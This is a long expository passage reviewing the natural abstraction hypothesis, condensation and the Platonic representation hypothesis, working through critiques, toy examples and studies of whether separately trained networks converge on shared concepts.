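In 2023, before the translation theorem appeared in its present form, Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the programme's mathematics in detail. Soares published a shorter and harsher review soon afterwards. All four were sympathetic to the programme's aims but thought the results supported much less than Wentworth's descriptions suggested.

They objected that the theorems held only in an infinite limit. For example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing next to it, but noise would destroy information about that speed long before it reached another galaxy. A definition based on what survives to infinity would exclude the gear's rotation, which is one of Wentworth's standard examples of an abstraction. Soares found that one of the theorems about redundant information needed infinitely many variables, and pointed out that there are only finitely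 many windows. Wentworth agreed that finite results were the right goal and said they were harder to get than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it needs only two observations and includes explicit error terms.

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't settle how to divide the world into observations. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles whose positions are always either both positive or both negative, so each position gives some information about the other. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers may give no information about each other. The redundant information would then disappear, although the system is the same. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into small regions of space and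 time. Chan, Lang and Jenner remained sceptical because physicists find the centre of mass a reasonable variable.

The 2025 theorem avoids this dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on X1 and X2. It also assumes that they make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2, since its error terms cover only mediation and redundancy. Both assumptions are hard to meet for a person and a neural network, or for a model that receives pixels and one that receives words.

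Soares's deepest objection was that the theorems don't explain why the world so often allows simple summaries, or how to find them. He focused on an older result that generalises a statistical theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. Roughly, it shows that if a short summary contains everything that a large body of data reveals about some underlying quantity, then most of the data must follow a particularly convenient kind of probability distribution. But the result assumes that such a summary exists. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap and that he had been overlooking it. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he had been overexcited when he claimed to have basically proved that summaries at a distance are low-dimensional. He had relied on intuitions from physics, where deterministic constraints are usually simple, and now thought that they arguably aren't simple in general. The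 theorems therefore don't establish that the world abstracts well, and the claim still depends on examples.

Another objection is that the theorems are about how much information a variable contains, not how a mind stores it. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, so the usual measures of information treat the two as equivalent, even though nobody could practically recover the original from it. The translation theorem has the same weakness. Alice's latent might be a function of Bob's that no one could ever compute, and the theorem gives a researcher searching for "dog" in a network's activations no guidance on what to look for. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had been working mainly on this problem for the past month.

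Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that no major experiments had been run almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He preferred to work out the right quantities first, because otherwise it would be hard to know whether an experiment was measuring them.

### What remains unsolved

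In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the central problem. By 2025 he and Lorell had shifted most of their effort to finding the next foothold, but did not yet know what it would look like.

The question of form was still open, and so was the question of laws. The theory might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables in a gas law, but it wouldn't give the equation that connects them. Wentworth also wants to explain why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. He and Lorell have partial results on this. They can sometimes divide a summary of a circuit into separate wires and transistors by looking for parts of the summary that are natural latents over different pieces of the circuit.

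The last problem on the list is how to recover details from a summary. Knowing that a tree is in a certain place isn't enough to generate a realistic small patch of its bark, because the patch has to fit the material around it, and nobody knows how to generate that material either.

Some readers doubted that these were the right problems. One suggested that diagrams are common only because human minds can't follow many interacting causes at once. No textbook uses a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If that is right, the use of diagrams reflects how people think more than how the world is structured. Another reader thought that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree", and that a useful theory would have to begin with detailed study of many individual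 concepts.

### Condensation and other theories

The most developed alternative is *condensation*, which Sam Eisenstat introduced in a 2025 paper. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The task is to organise the information so that the total length of the notebooks fetched is as short as possible for every set of questions, regardless of how much shelf space or effort from the clerk this takes.

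In the example of the two dog photographs, the questions ask what each photograph shows. Recording the breed takes three bits, and recording each pose takes two. If one notebook contains everything, answering a question about a single photograph takes seven bits when five would be enough. If each photograph has its own notebook, answering a visitor who asks about both takes ten bits when seven would be enough, because the breed is recorded twice. The best solution is a breed notebook with tags for both photographs and a separate pose notebook for each. One photograph then takes five bits and both together take seven, which is the minimum in each case. Eisenstat calls this a *perfect condensation*. The notebooks correspond to latent variables, and the breed notebook is the natural latent.

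Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data must correspond. A notebook may not match its counterpart on its own, but the two match when each is combined with the more widely tagged notebooks that the clerk always fetches with it. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. They also showed that any approximate natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error.

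Condensation also works where natural latents are too simple. Suppose a third photograph shows a dog of a different breed in the same weather as the other two. No single variable is a natural latent over all three photographs, because weather alone doesn't explain why the first two show the same breed, and the third doesn't reveal that breed. A condensation can have a weather notebook tagged for all three photographs and a breed notebook tagged for the first two. This is closer to how people use concepts, since most of what we know about dogs applies to only some of the things we see.

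Like natural latents, perfect condensations don't always exist. Demski notes that some data doesn't have even an approximately perfect one. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Demski finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, although the results depend on it.

Eisenstat raises a more specific doubt in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). He has defined an "almost perfect" condensation, for which two models should agree closely. But there are reasons to think that many natural cases, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, don't have one. A model of a scene might use one latent for the position of a tree and others for its branches. It should be possible to work out the tree's position from any reasonable sample of points, even one that misses a particular branch. This is easy if the tree is much larger than the branch.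 If their sizes are similar, a sample that misses the branch may also be too poor to locate the tree, and the two latents become hard to separate. Eisenstat expects that in some such cases each variable in one model will depend on a small group of variables in the other. Two minds could then translate between their descriptions without having matching concepts.

Machine-learning researchers have approached the problem through *identifiability*: they assume that a process with hidden variables generated the data, and ask when a learner is bound to recover those variables. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that a learner can recover hidden concepts without assuming any particular type of concept, provided that the classes in the data are diverse enough. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) develops a general theorem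 for methods that extract concepts from a network's representations. These researchers assume that the process behind the data contains the concepts. Wentworth and Eisenstat start only from the probabilities of the observations, so they still have to show that the world has the structure their theorems need.

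## Whether shared similarities imply shared concepts

A kernel and a natural latent are different kinds of mathematical object, so two minds could agree on one without agreeing on the other. A kernel is a table that gives, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of the vectors a model assigns to them. If two models have exactly the same table, their vectors can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. A natural latent is a single variable, such as the breed of the dog in two photographs. The variable carries the same information whether a model numbers the breeds alphabetically or by weight, and its definition doesn't specify how similar the breeds are, such as whether a collie is more like a sheepdog or a pug.

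| | Kernel (Platonic hypothesis) | Natural latent (natural abstraction hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| What minds share | A similarity for each pair of inputs | A variable that explains what the parts of a system have in common |
| Over what | All pairs from a collection of inputs | Two or more parts of one system |
| Main assumptions | Contrastive training, one-to-one observation of events, a smooth enough world | Both minds make the same predictions about the same parts, and each mind's latent satisfies mediation |
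| What may still differ | The direction of the axes, and which groups of inputs a model treats as a concept | All distances, and everything else in the model |
| What the theory guarantees | The same kernel in every modality, up to a constant | One mind's natural latent is a function of whatever latent the other uses |

The PMI kernel of Huh and colleagues and natural latents can nevertheless come from the same probabilities. The kernel and the frequency of each event together determine the probability of every pair, and those probabilities determine whether the pair has a natural latent. Two models with the same kernel and the same frequencies therefore imply the same natural latents over those pairs. But the pairs may have no natural latents, as two small invented worlds, neither from the literature, show.

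### A kennel and a beach

A hypothetical microphone records barks and whines at a kennel, and waves and gulls at a beach. All four sounds are equally common. 99% of the time, the next sound comes from the same place as the last one, and is then equally likely to be either of that place's two sounds.

Then a bark followed by a whine makes up 12.375% of successive pairs, where chance would give 6.25%. The ratio is 1.98, so the PMI is log 1.98, or about 0.68. A bark followed by a wave makes up only 0.125% of pairs, so its PMI is log 0.02, or about −3.91. The kernel has one block for the kennel and one for the beach, with 0.68 everywhere inside the blocks and −3.91 everywhere outside them.

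The place where the first sound occurred is very nearly a natural latent. Mediation holds exactly, because once an observer knows the place, it doesn't help to know whether the first sound was a bark or a whine. Redundancy holds approximately. The first sound gives away the place for certain, while the second points to the wrong place 1% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

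out of one bit. By the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, anyone whose latent fully explains the connection between successive sounds must have a latent that determines the place to within 0.16 bits. In this world, a shared kernel and a shared concept come to much the same thing.

A neighbour score would still be a poor guide to how good the concept is. Suppose the microphone moves more often, so that successive sounds share a place only 60% of the time. The PMI values shrink to log 1.2 and log 0.8, but every sound keeps the same nearest neighbours, so a bark's is still the whine. Models of the two worlds would therefore get a perfect mutual nearest-neighbour score. Yet the second sound now leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about where the first one occurred, so the place has almost stopped being a natural latent. Comparing the full kernels would reveal the difference.

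### Twelve hues on a ring

In the other world, twelve hues lie on a ring. At each step the hue stays the same, moves one place clockwise or one place anticlockwise, with equal probability. Knowing the current hue cuts the possibilities for the next one from twelve to three, so successive hues share log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits of information.

Each hue occurs next to itself, or next to either neighbour on the ring, four times as often as chance. The other pairs never occur, so the PMI kernel breaks down if it counts only successive hues, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One fix is to count hues up to six steps apart, which is enough to reach the far side of the ring. The other is to drop the logarithm, as Balestriero and LeCun do. Their idealised learner scales the table of pair probabilities by how common the events are, and uses the leading eigenvectors of the scaled table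 as coordinates. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that the scaled table only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue, and the leading ones have the largest eigenvalues.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that the resulting representation is unique up to rotation if the last eigenvalue the learner uses is larger than the next one. On the ring, leaving aside a pattern that is the same for every hue, the largest eigenvalues are 0.91, 0.91, 0.67 and 0.67. The second is larger than the third, so a learner with two dimensions always arranges the hues in a circle. A learner with only one dimension could flatten the circle along any direction, because the first two eigenvalues are equal. For the kennel and the beach, the eigenvalues are 0.98, 0 and 0, so a single dimension representing the place is enough.

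The ring also illustrates Li's objection, because the circle comes entirely from training pairs whose members differ in hue. If both members of every pair showed the same hue, the scaled table would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every eigenvalue would then be 1, and the learner could arrange the hues in any order.

So two learners with two dimensions each will agree completely on how similar the hues are, but this world has no exact natural latent. Such a latent would have to be redundant, meaning that an observer would get the same value for it from the first hue as from the second. Since hue 1 can come before hue 2, the latent must have the same value for both. The same goes for hues 2 and 3, and so on round the ring, so it has the same value for all twelve hues and explains none of the 2 bits.

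Approximate natural latents don't do much better. One candidate is the half of the ring, hues 1 to 6 or hues 7 to 12, that contains the first hue. The second hue usually determines which half that is. But if the second hue is 1, 6, 7 or 12, it is next to a cut, and there is a one-in-three chance that the first hue was on the other side. These four hues leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty each and the rest leave none, so the redundancy error, which is the average, is about 0.31 bits. The latent therefore captures only 0.69 of the 2 bits that the hues share, which leaves a mediation error of 1.31 bits. If the ring is cut into quarters instead, both errors are 0.61 bits. Using the exact first hue as the latent removes the mediation error but raises the redundancy error to 1.58 bits.

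Suppose that Alice cuts the ring in this way, while Bob cuts it at right angles to hers, with hues 4 to 9 in one half and the rest in the other. Both cuts have the same errors. Each of Bob's halves contains three hues from each of Alice's, so learning which half Bob has in mind gives no information about hers. Alice and Bob make the same predictions and have the same kernel, but their concepts are unrelated. This doesn't contradict the natural latent theorem, which here only limits the uncertainty about Alice's half to about 1.9 bits, more than the one bit that the half contains.

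Huh and colleagues found that pixels and colour words give roughly the same layout of colours, but this agreement doesn't determine where green ends and blue begins.

*Reality and Practice* makes a related argument about the whole hypothesis. The kernels compare only relations between inputs, and the kernel that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic of which events occur together, so ideal objects of the kind Plato described are an addition to the mathematics. The paper instead uses Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a category overlap with one another but no single feature is common to all of them. The ring is a simple example, since hue 1 and hue 7 never occur together but a chain of close neighbours connects them. But the kennel and the beach show that some data has sharper divisions. The paper is right that a kernel doesn't require such divisions, but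 whether the world has them is a separate, empirical question.

### Whether concepts are discrete

Wentworth thinks the world mostly has such divisions. He has argued that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it. If so, a speaker can pick out a single abstraction by pointing only roughly at it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require every mind to use every abstraction. People who have always lived on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But if two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, Wentworth doesn't expect their concepts to differ slightly, even if they would define the word differently. He says this is why people can learn a word from a few examples. It also fits how concepts survive discoveries. When people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they concluded that trees are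 made of cells, not that the things they had been calling trees were something else.

The kennel and the beach fit Wentworth's description. If a listener wrongly separates the bark from the other three sounds, the redundancy error rises from 0.08 to 0.52 bits and the mediation error from zero to 0.63 bits, when the sounds share only 0.92 bits in total. Every other incorrect division also does much worse than the correct one.

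The ring, by contrast, can be cut in half in six ways, all with the same errors, and moving the cut by one place moves only two hues to the other group. A ring of 1,200 hues could be cut in half in 600 ways, and the closest would differ on only two hues. A listener who had seen a few examples could not tell which cut a speaker meant.

Wentworth could answer that half a ring is not a natural abstraction, so it is no counterexample. That seems right, but it makes discreteness partly a claim about how much of the world resembles the kennel and the beach. Kernel convergence can't show how much does, because both worlds have stable kernels. And since people have words for colours, some human concepts might not correspond to any good natural latent.

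### Shared concepts without shared neighbours

Models can also share a concept while disagreeing about which inputs are similar. Suppose a model gives two coordinates to each of nine photographs of three dogs, each photographed once in three kinds of light. The first coordinate is 0, 10 or 20, depending on the dog, and the second is 0, 1 or 2, depending on the light. Every photograph's two nearest neighbours are then the other two photographs of the same dog.

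A second model uses the same coordinates but stretches the second axis by a factor of 100. In this model, every photograph's two nearest neighbours are the other photographs in the same light. The two models' lists of neighbours have no entries in common, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0, while chance would give 0.25. Yet a probe that reads the first axis identifies the dog perfectly in both models, with the same thresholds. The natural latents are also the same, because stretching an axis destroys no information.

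A low neighbour score is therefore weak evidence against shared concepts. An exactly matching kernel, however, guarantees that two models make the same concepts available, though it doesn't determine which of those concepts either model uses. If one model's vectors are a rotation of the other's, the same rotation turns any probe for the first model into an equally accurate probe for the second. In the world of hues, someone could read both Alice's half and Bob's half off either model's circle.

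### What equal predictions guarantee

Research on identifiability connects these two kinds of agreement by studying how much a training objective determines about a model's vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a central result for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Each of these models computes a vector f(x) for the input x and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The model gives y a probability proportional to the exponential of the inner product of f(x) and g(y).

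Take two possible next words, "dog" and "wolf". The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(g(dog) − g(wolf)) · f(x)

If a second model makes identical predictions, its own vectors must give the same number. When the vectors have M dimensions, M suitable pairs of words give M linear equations, and solving them gives

f′(x) = A f(x)

where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. The proof needs at least M + 1 outputs whose vectors vary in enough directions. Language models usually satisfy this easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

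The matrix A can stretch some axes more than others. For example, multiplying one axis of f by 100 and dividing the same axis of g by 100 leaves a model's predictions unchanged. The two models of the dog photographs could therefore be next-token predictors with identical outputs. In this family, equal predictions guarantee that a linear probe on one model has an equally accurate counterpart on the other, but they don't guarantee that an input has the same neighbours in both.

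Real transformers have somewhat less freedom, because most of them rescale each internal vector to a standard length before the next layer reads it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the next layer can then compensate for a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation with at most an overall scaling. The angles inside each model therefore affect what it does, but this constraint applies to each model separately and doesn't make two separately trained models match. The paper also considers the vectors that most increase a model's tendency to produce each word. It proves that, once each set of vectors is centred, a rotation and an overall scaling connect two models' sets exactly when their similarity tables agree up to scale. Finding such a rotation is therefore equivalent to finding a matching kernel. Murphy and Brostow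 suggest that a shared world may make the tables agree, but leave this for others to test.

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues also bears on Wentworth's example of a system that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs. In this family of models, the last layer can't remain encrypted if the predictions are equal, but earlier layers could, because later ones might do the decrypting. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the guarantee to earlier layers when the rest of the network doesn't distort distances much. If no small distance grows or shrinks by more than a factor of 1 + L, the earlier vectors agree up to a rotation and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). An L of 0.1 already gives a factor of 0.46. Decryption turns tiny differences into large ones, so L would be very large and the guarantee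 too loose to be useful. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to check in practice.

A bigger problem is that separately trained models never make exactly equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that nearly equal predictions guarantee much less about the similarity of two models' representations than exactly equal predictions do. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the usual training loss. It measures how much worse, on average, one model's probabilities predict data generated by the other than the other's own probabilities do.

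One construction starts with a classifier that places images in clusters, one near each label's output vector. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order, so that dogs might be next to wolves in one model and next to teapots in the other. Lengthening the output vectors raises the probability that both classifiers assign to the correct label, and their predictions become arbitrarily close. The clusters don't move, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. The classifiers still disagree about outputs to which both assign extremely low probability, but these hardly affect the KL divergence.

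Nielsen and colleagues found similar mismatches between real networks that classified small photographs about equally well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. This fits the Platonic claim about scale, but it also suggests that something about large networks besides their accuracy makes their representations similar.

The 2025 paper also defined a different measure of closeness that does guarantee similar representations. A year later, in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the group proved the same kind of guarantee for the distance between two models' logits, the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. This measure counts a difference on an unlikely output as much as a difference on a likely one. If the logits are close enough, the models' last-layer vectors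 must be close to linear transformations of each other.

A small KL divergence can also ensure close logits if every output has probability at least τ, but the bound on the squared logit distance is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least about 23 million.

This affected distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On an image dataset with labelled attributes, a student trained with the standard KL divergence loss lost much of the structure that let a linear probe read those attributes from the teacher, while a student trained to match the teacher's logits kept it. Imitating a model's outputs well is therefore not enough to preserve the concepts that people can read from it, and low prediction loss alone can't explain why separately trained networks share such concepts when they do.

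### Recovering the variables behind the data

None of these results show that the shared representation matches anything in the world. Nelson and colleagues distinguish *statistical identifiability*, where repeated training gives the same representation, from *structural identifiability*, where that representation corresponds to the hidden variables that generated the data. This distinction closely follows the two parts of the Platonic hypothesis, that capable networks learn similar representations and that these representations reflect reality.

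In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a structural result about a world whose hidden variables specify a point on a sphere, with every point equally likely. A one-to-one process turns each point into an observation, such as an image. The two observations in a positive pair come from nearby points, with one distributed around the other in a particular bell shape.

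The proof has three steps. First, with an unlimited number of negative examples, the contrastive loss measures how far the learner's implied distribution of pairs is from the true one. Second, a learner that matches the true distribution must preserve the inner product between any two hidden points. Third, a smooth map that preserves these inner products can only be a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall scaling, so the learner has recovered the hidden variables up to those transformations.

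The simplest sphere is a circle, so a continuous version of the ring of hues can satisfy these conditions. A contrastive learner would then recover the true hue of every observation, but there would still be no natural place to divide the circle. Hidden variables such as hue need not be redundant across parts of the world, so recovering them is different from finding a natural latent.

A rotation can also mix the hidden variables. If they are a dog's size and the brightness of the light, each coordinate may depend on both. A probe trained on labelled examples can still read the size, but someone without labels would not know which direction represents it. Zimmermann and colleagues reduce this ambiguity to the order and signs of the coordinates for hidden variables in a box-shaped space, but only if positive pairs follow a special kind of distribution. Nelson and colleagues apply independent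 component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. In a model of microscope images, this separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches.

Li makes a similar point about JEPAs. Matched examples can determine the rotation between two models, but identifying the individual components requires further information about what they mean. The training objective provides neither the matched examples nor this further information.

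The structural theorems also depend on idealised training pairs. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, point out that earlier results assume that, between the two members of a pair, either all hidden variables change by the same amount or some don't change at all. But developers often make pairs by cropping a photograph, sometimes to a few pixels, which changes some variables much more than others. Rusak and colleagues' modified loss provably handles this case, and in experiments on real photographs it recovered information that the ordinary loss had discarded. However, the resulting models did worse on the tasks people wanted them for. A representation that captures more of the world's variables therefore doesn't always perform best, and developers usually select for performance. Zimmermann and colleagues, though, found that contrastive learners often recovered the hidden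 variables even when the data violated some of the theorem's assumptions, so the idealisation may matter less than the proofs suggest.

### A Platonic hypothesis with concepts built in

In June 2026, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, restated the Platonic hypothesis so that it refers to concepts directly. In their version, reality consists of a list x of K concept values. For each domain i, such as photographs or text, a generator g turns the list into an observation, and a network φ turns the observation into a vector. The hypothesis is that for every such network there is a function ψ that recovers the original list:

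ψᵢ(φᵢ(gᵢ(x))) = x

A second hypothesis is that the concepts also vary independently and that only a few of the K values are non-zero at once. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach might involve "dog", "sand" and "sea" but none of several thousand other concepts.

This goes well beyond what Huh and colleagues measured. It assumes that a common list of concepts exists and that every domain preserves all of it, so captions that leave things out are a problem here too. The first hypothesis is also very permissive by itself, because ψ could be a decryption procedure. Most of the useful content comes from requiring the concepts to be sparse and ψ to have a simple form. Dhimoila and colleagues assume these hypotheses for their method. The ring of hues would violate the second hypothesis if each hue were a concept, since one hue rules out the others.

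They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, about individual inputs, from a weak version, about overall distributions. Rotating the ring by any number of places or reflecting it gives the same distribution, so there are 24 equally good ways to match one model's hues to another's. Red in one could correspond to green in the other. Balestriero and LeCun prove that one matched example per dimension is enough to find the right rotation, provided the examples point in independent directions. For the ring, two matched hues are enough, as long as they are not opposite each other.

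Two models' representations of an input can match without their concepts matching. Dhimoila and colleagues use *translation* to mean that one model's concepts can reconstruct the other model's vector for the same input, and *concept consistency* to mean that the same concepts are active in both models. A feature dictionary usually has many more concepts than the vector has dimensions, eight times as many in these experiments, so different concept activations can produce the same vector. Translation and consistency would be equivalent only if this could not happen. In tests on synthetic data and real networks, achieving one property did not reliably achieve the other.

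Dhimoila and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Suppose "dog" is entry 12 in one model's dictionary and entry 40 in the other's. Training the dictionaries for translation can make each one store a second copy of "dog" under the other's number. Both models' vectors then translate correctly, but a photograph of a dog still activates entry 12 in one dictionary and entry 40 in the other.

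## Whether convergence comes from the world, the data or the learner

Separately trained networks might develop similar representations because they all model the same world, because people produced the data for all of them, or because they all learn in much the same way. Some of the similarity that Huh and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments came from how they measured it, and these explanations don't need to account for that part.

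### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which larger networks can score higher without being more alike. First, wider networks produce vectors with more dimensions. When vectors have thousands of dimensions and there are only 1,024 inputs, even unrelated sets of vectors appear somewhat similar under CKA, which compares whole similarity tables. This chance score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Second, Huh and colleagues kept only the best match between layers, so deeper networks had more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

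The correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match their photographs, then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold that shuffled captions exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is the amount by which the real captions beat this threshold, divided by the gap between the threshold and a perfect score of 1. If the real captions score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

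Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The language model's capability became less correlated with linear CKA, falling from 0.86 to 0.45, but its correlation with the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends on the distances between close neighbours showed no alignment. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

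*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a measure that is global but ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Tree agreement generally rose with capability, and across 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour score.

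They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement reduced the weight to 0.39, the average local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Any stricter rule would lower the scores, but the scores also rose less with capability as the rule got stricter, which suggests that distances converge much less than relations do.

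*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes parts of both papers. It finds that about 88% of the links shared by two trees join an input to its single nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. It also shows that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When the paper instead compared middle layers or last layers, the trend kept its original direction under calibrated CKA. Whether global geometry converges therefore remains open.

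Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour agreement falls sharply in larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph might be other dogs, but among a million they might all be collies running on beaches. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to this finer comparison. The remaining evidence is therefore strongest for fairly coarse groupings.

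Disagreement between models over distances doesn't necessarily count against a claim about concepts, because natural latents don't depend on distances. But agreement over neighbours isn't good evidence for natural latents, as the kennel and beach example showed. A shared tree comes a little closer to a shared concept, because cutting its longest links divides the inputs into groups. Two models with the same tree could still produce different groups if their longest links differ.

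*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) suggests why agreement might be limited in this way. A model can place unrelated concepts at any distance from each other, so only related concepts should end up in similar arrangements across models. The paper predicts that models will also converge on distant but related concepts, once a method can separate these from unrelated pairs.

### Evidence from physical systems

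In *The Plan*, Wentworth distinguishes two ways of studying natural abstractions. In the *territory-first* approach, researchers start with a physical system and try to show that its own behaviour makes certain summaries uniquely useful. For example, collisions make energy such a summary for a gas. They say very little about the mind that uses the summary. In the *mind-first* approach, researchers would train several architectures on data from real physical systems, look for what the networks represent in common, and work back to the abstractions in the world.

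The Platonic experiments are mind-first evidence. To work back from them to the world, researchers would need to know how structure in an environment gets into a network in general, and Wentworth calls this side of the problem "much more wide open". Without such a theory, a shared feature could just as well have come from the data or the training method as from the world. Networks trained on data with little human culture in it help narrow down the source.

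*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others take text strings that encode a molecule's structure. Models with different kinds of input still represented small molecules similarly, with scores above the highest known for vision and language models. Agreement between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was nearly twice as strong as in the best small-molecule cases. The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representation resembled that of the best model.

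Convergence between models of molecules is better evidence for the world explanation than convergence on photographs, because the data doesn't depend on how a photographer chose to frame a subject. The molecular test also fits the Platonic theory's assumption of one-to-one observation. The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so each molecule's string contained most of the information in its three-dimensional positions.

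But in the same study, when Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, training data had a stronger influence than architecture. One model trained on small molecules was far from nearly all the other models that use atomic positions, including one with almost the same architecture that was trained on materials.

Models can also have similar representations because they are all failing. When materials models received molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all of them collapsed onto much the same low-information representation. By global measures, their representations were more similar for these molecules than for familiar materials, even though their predictions were worse. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that models have found the structure of the world unless their predictions are also accurate.

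Astronomy offers a similar test because physics connects different observations of the same object. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) notes that a galaxy's shape, motion, chemical composition and history of star formation all come from the same stars, gas and underlying matter. Researchers can therefore compare models' representations with something outside the models. Two models could still arrange galaxies alike without representing the physics that explains them, as the title of a later layer-by-layer study of the same dataset, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), suggests.

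Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, reasoned that if each model gives a noisy view of a common structure, a combination of models should be better than any single one. They combined 22 existing models' representations of galaxy images, and the combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. However, the improvement was larger when the models had more diverse architectures, which would also happen if the models had learned different, complementary things. The models were also general-purpose, so the result provides little evidence about learning without human data.

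Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict what happens next when an agent acts. Each network received features from a fixed vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, and learned to predict the features of the next frame. The five simulated environments included a maze, a pushing task and a rope. The networks all had the same transformer architecture and learned from the same kind of data, but their vision encoders differed.

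Predictors with transformer-based encoders generally grew more alike during training. Agreement usually dropped at the start and then often rose again, so the similarity didn't come only from their encoders. Several pairs were similar enough that a small learned adapter could connect the first layers of one to the later layers of the other without much loss in planning performance. The predictor with a ResNet encoder, an older convolutional design, didn't clearly converge with the rest.

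The ResNet predictor was usually worse at planning too, which might explain the gap in most cases but not in the maze. There it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the four predictors using the DINOv2 family of encoders, but it still resembled the reference model least. Sharing an environment and a task was not enough to make it converge, at least over the training that Li and colleagues tried.

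### Whose photographs and whose instruments

People produced almost all the data behind the vision and language results. They decide what to photograph, put it near the middle of the picture, and mention it in the caption. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the dog probably takes up more of the frame and more of the caption than any patch of sand. A vision model and a language model could both learn to treat the dog as a unit from the habits of photographers and writers. Large image and text collections also come mostly from the same internet, so the two modalities are less independent than they might seem.

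The instruments that collect data also reflect human senses and choices. Ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and microphones are mostly designed around human hearing. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures extend the range, but people also built the instruments that produce them, guided by their own theories of what was worth measuring. Adding such data may bring models closer to the world as people measure it, but other minds might measure it differently.

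A related argument concerns *coarse-graining*, or treating many detailed physical states as one. In one standard definition, the entropy of a gas depends on how finely an observer divides the possible positions and velocities of its molecules, and the laws of motion don't specify a division. If observers choose the level of description, the abstractions at that level depend partly on the observers.

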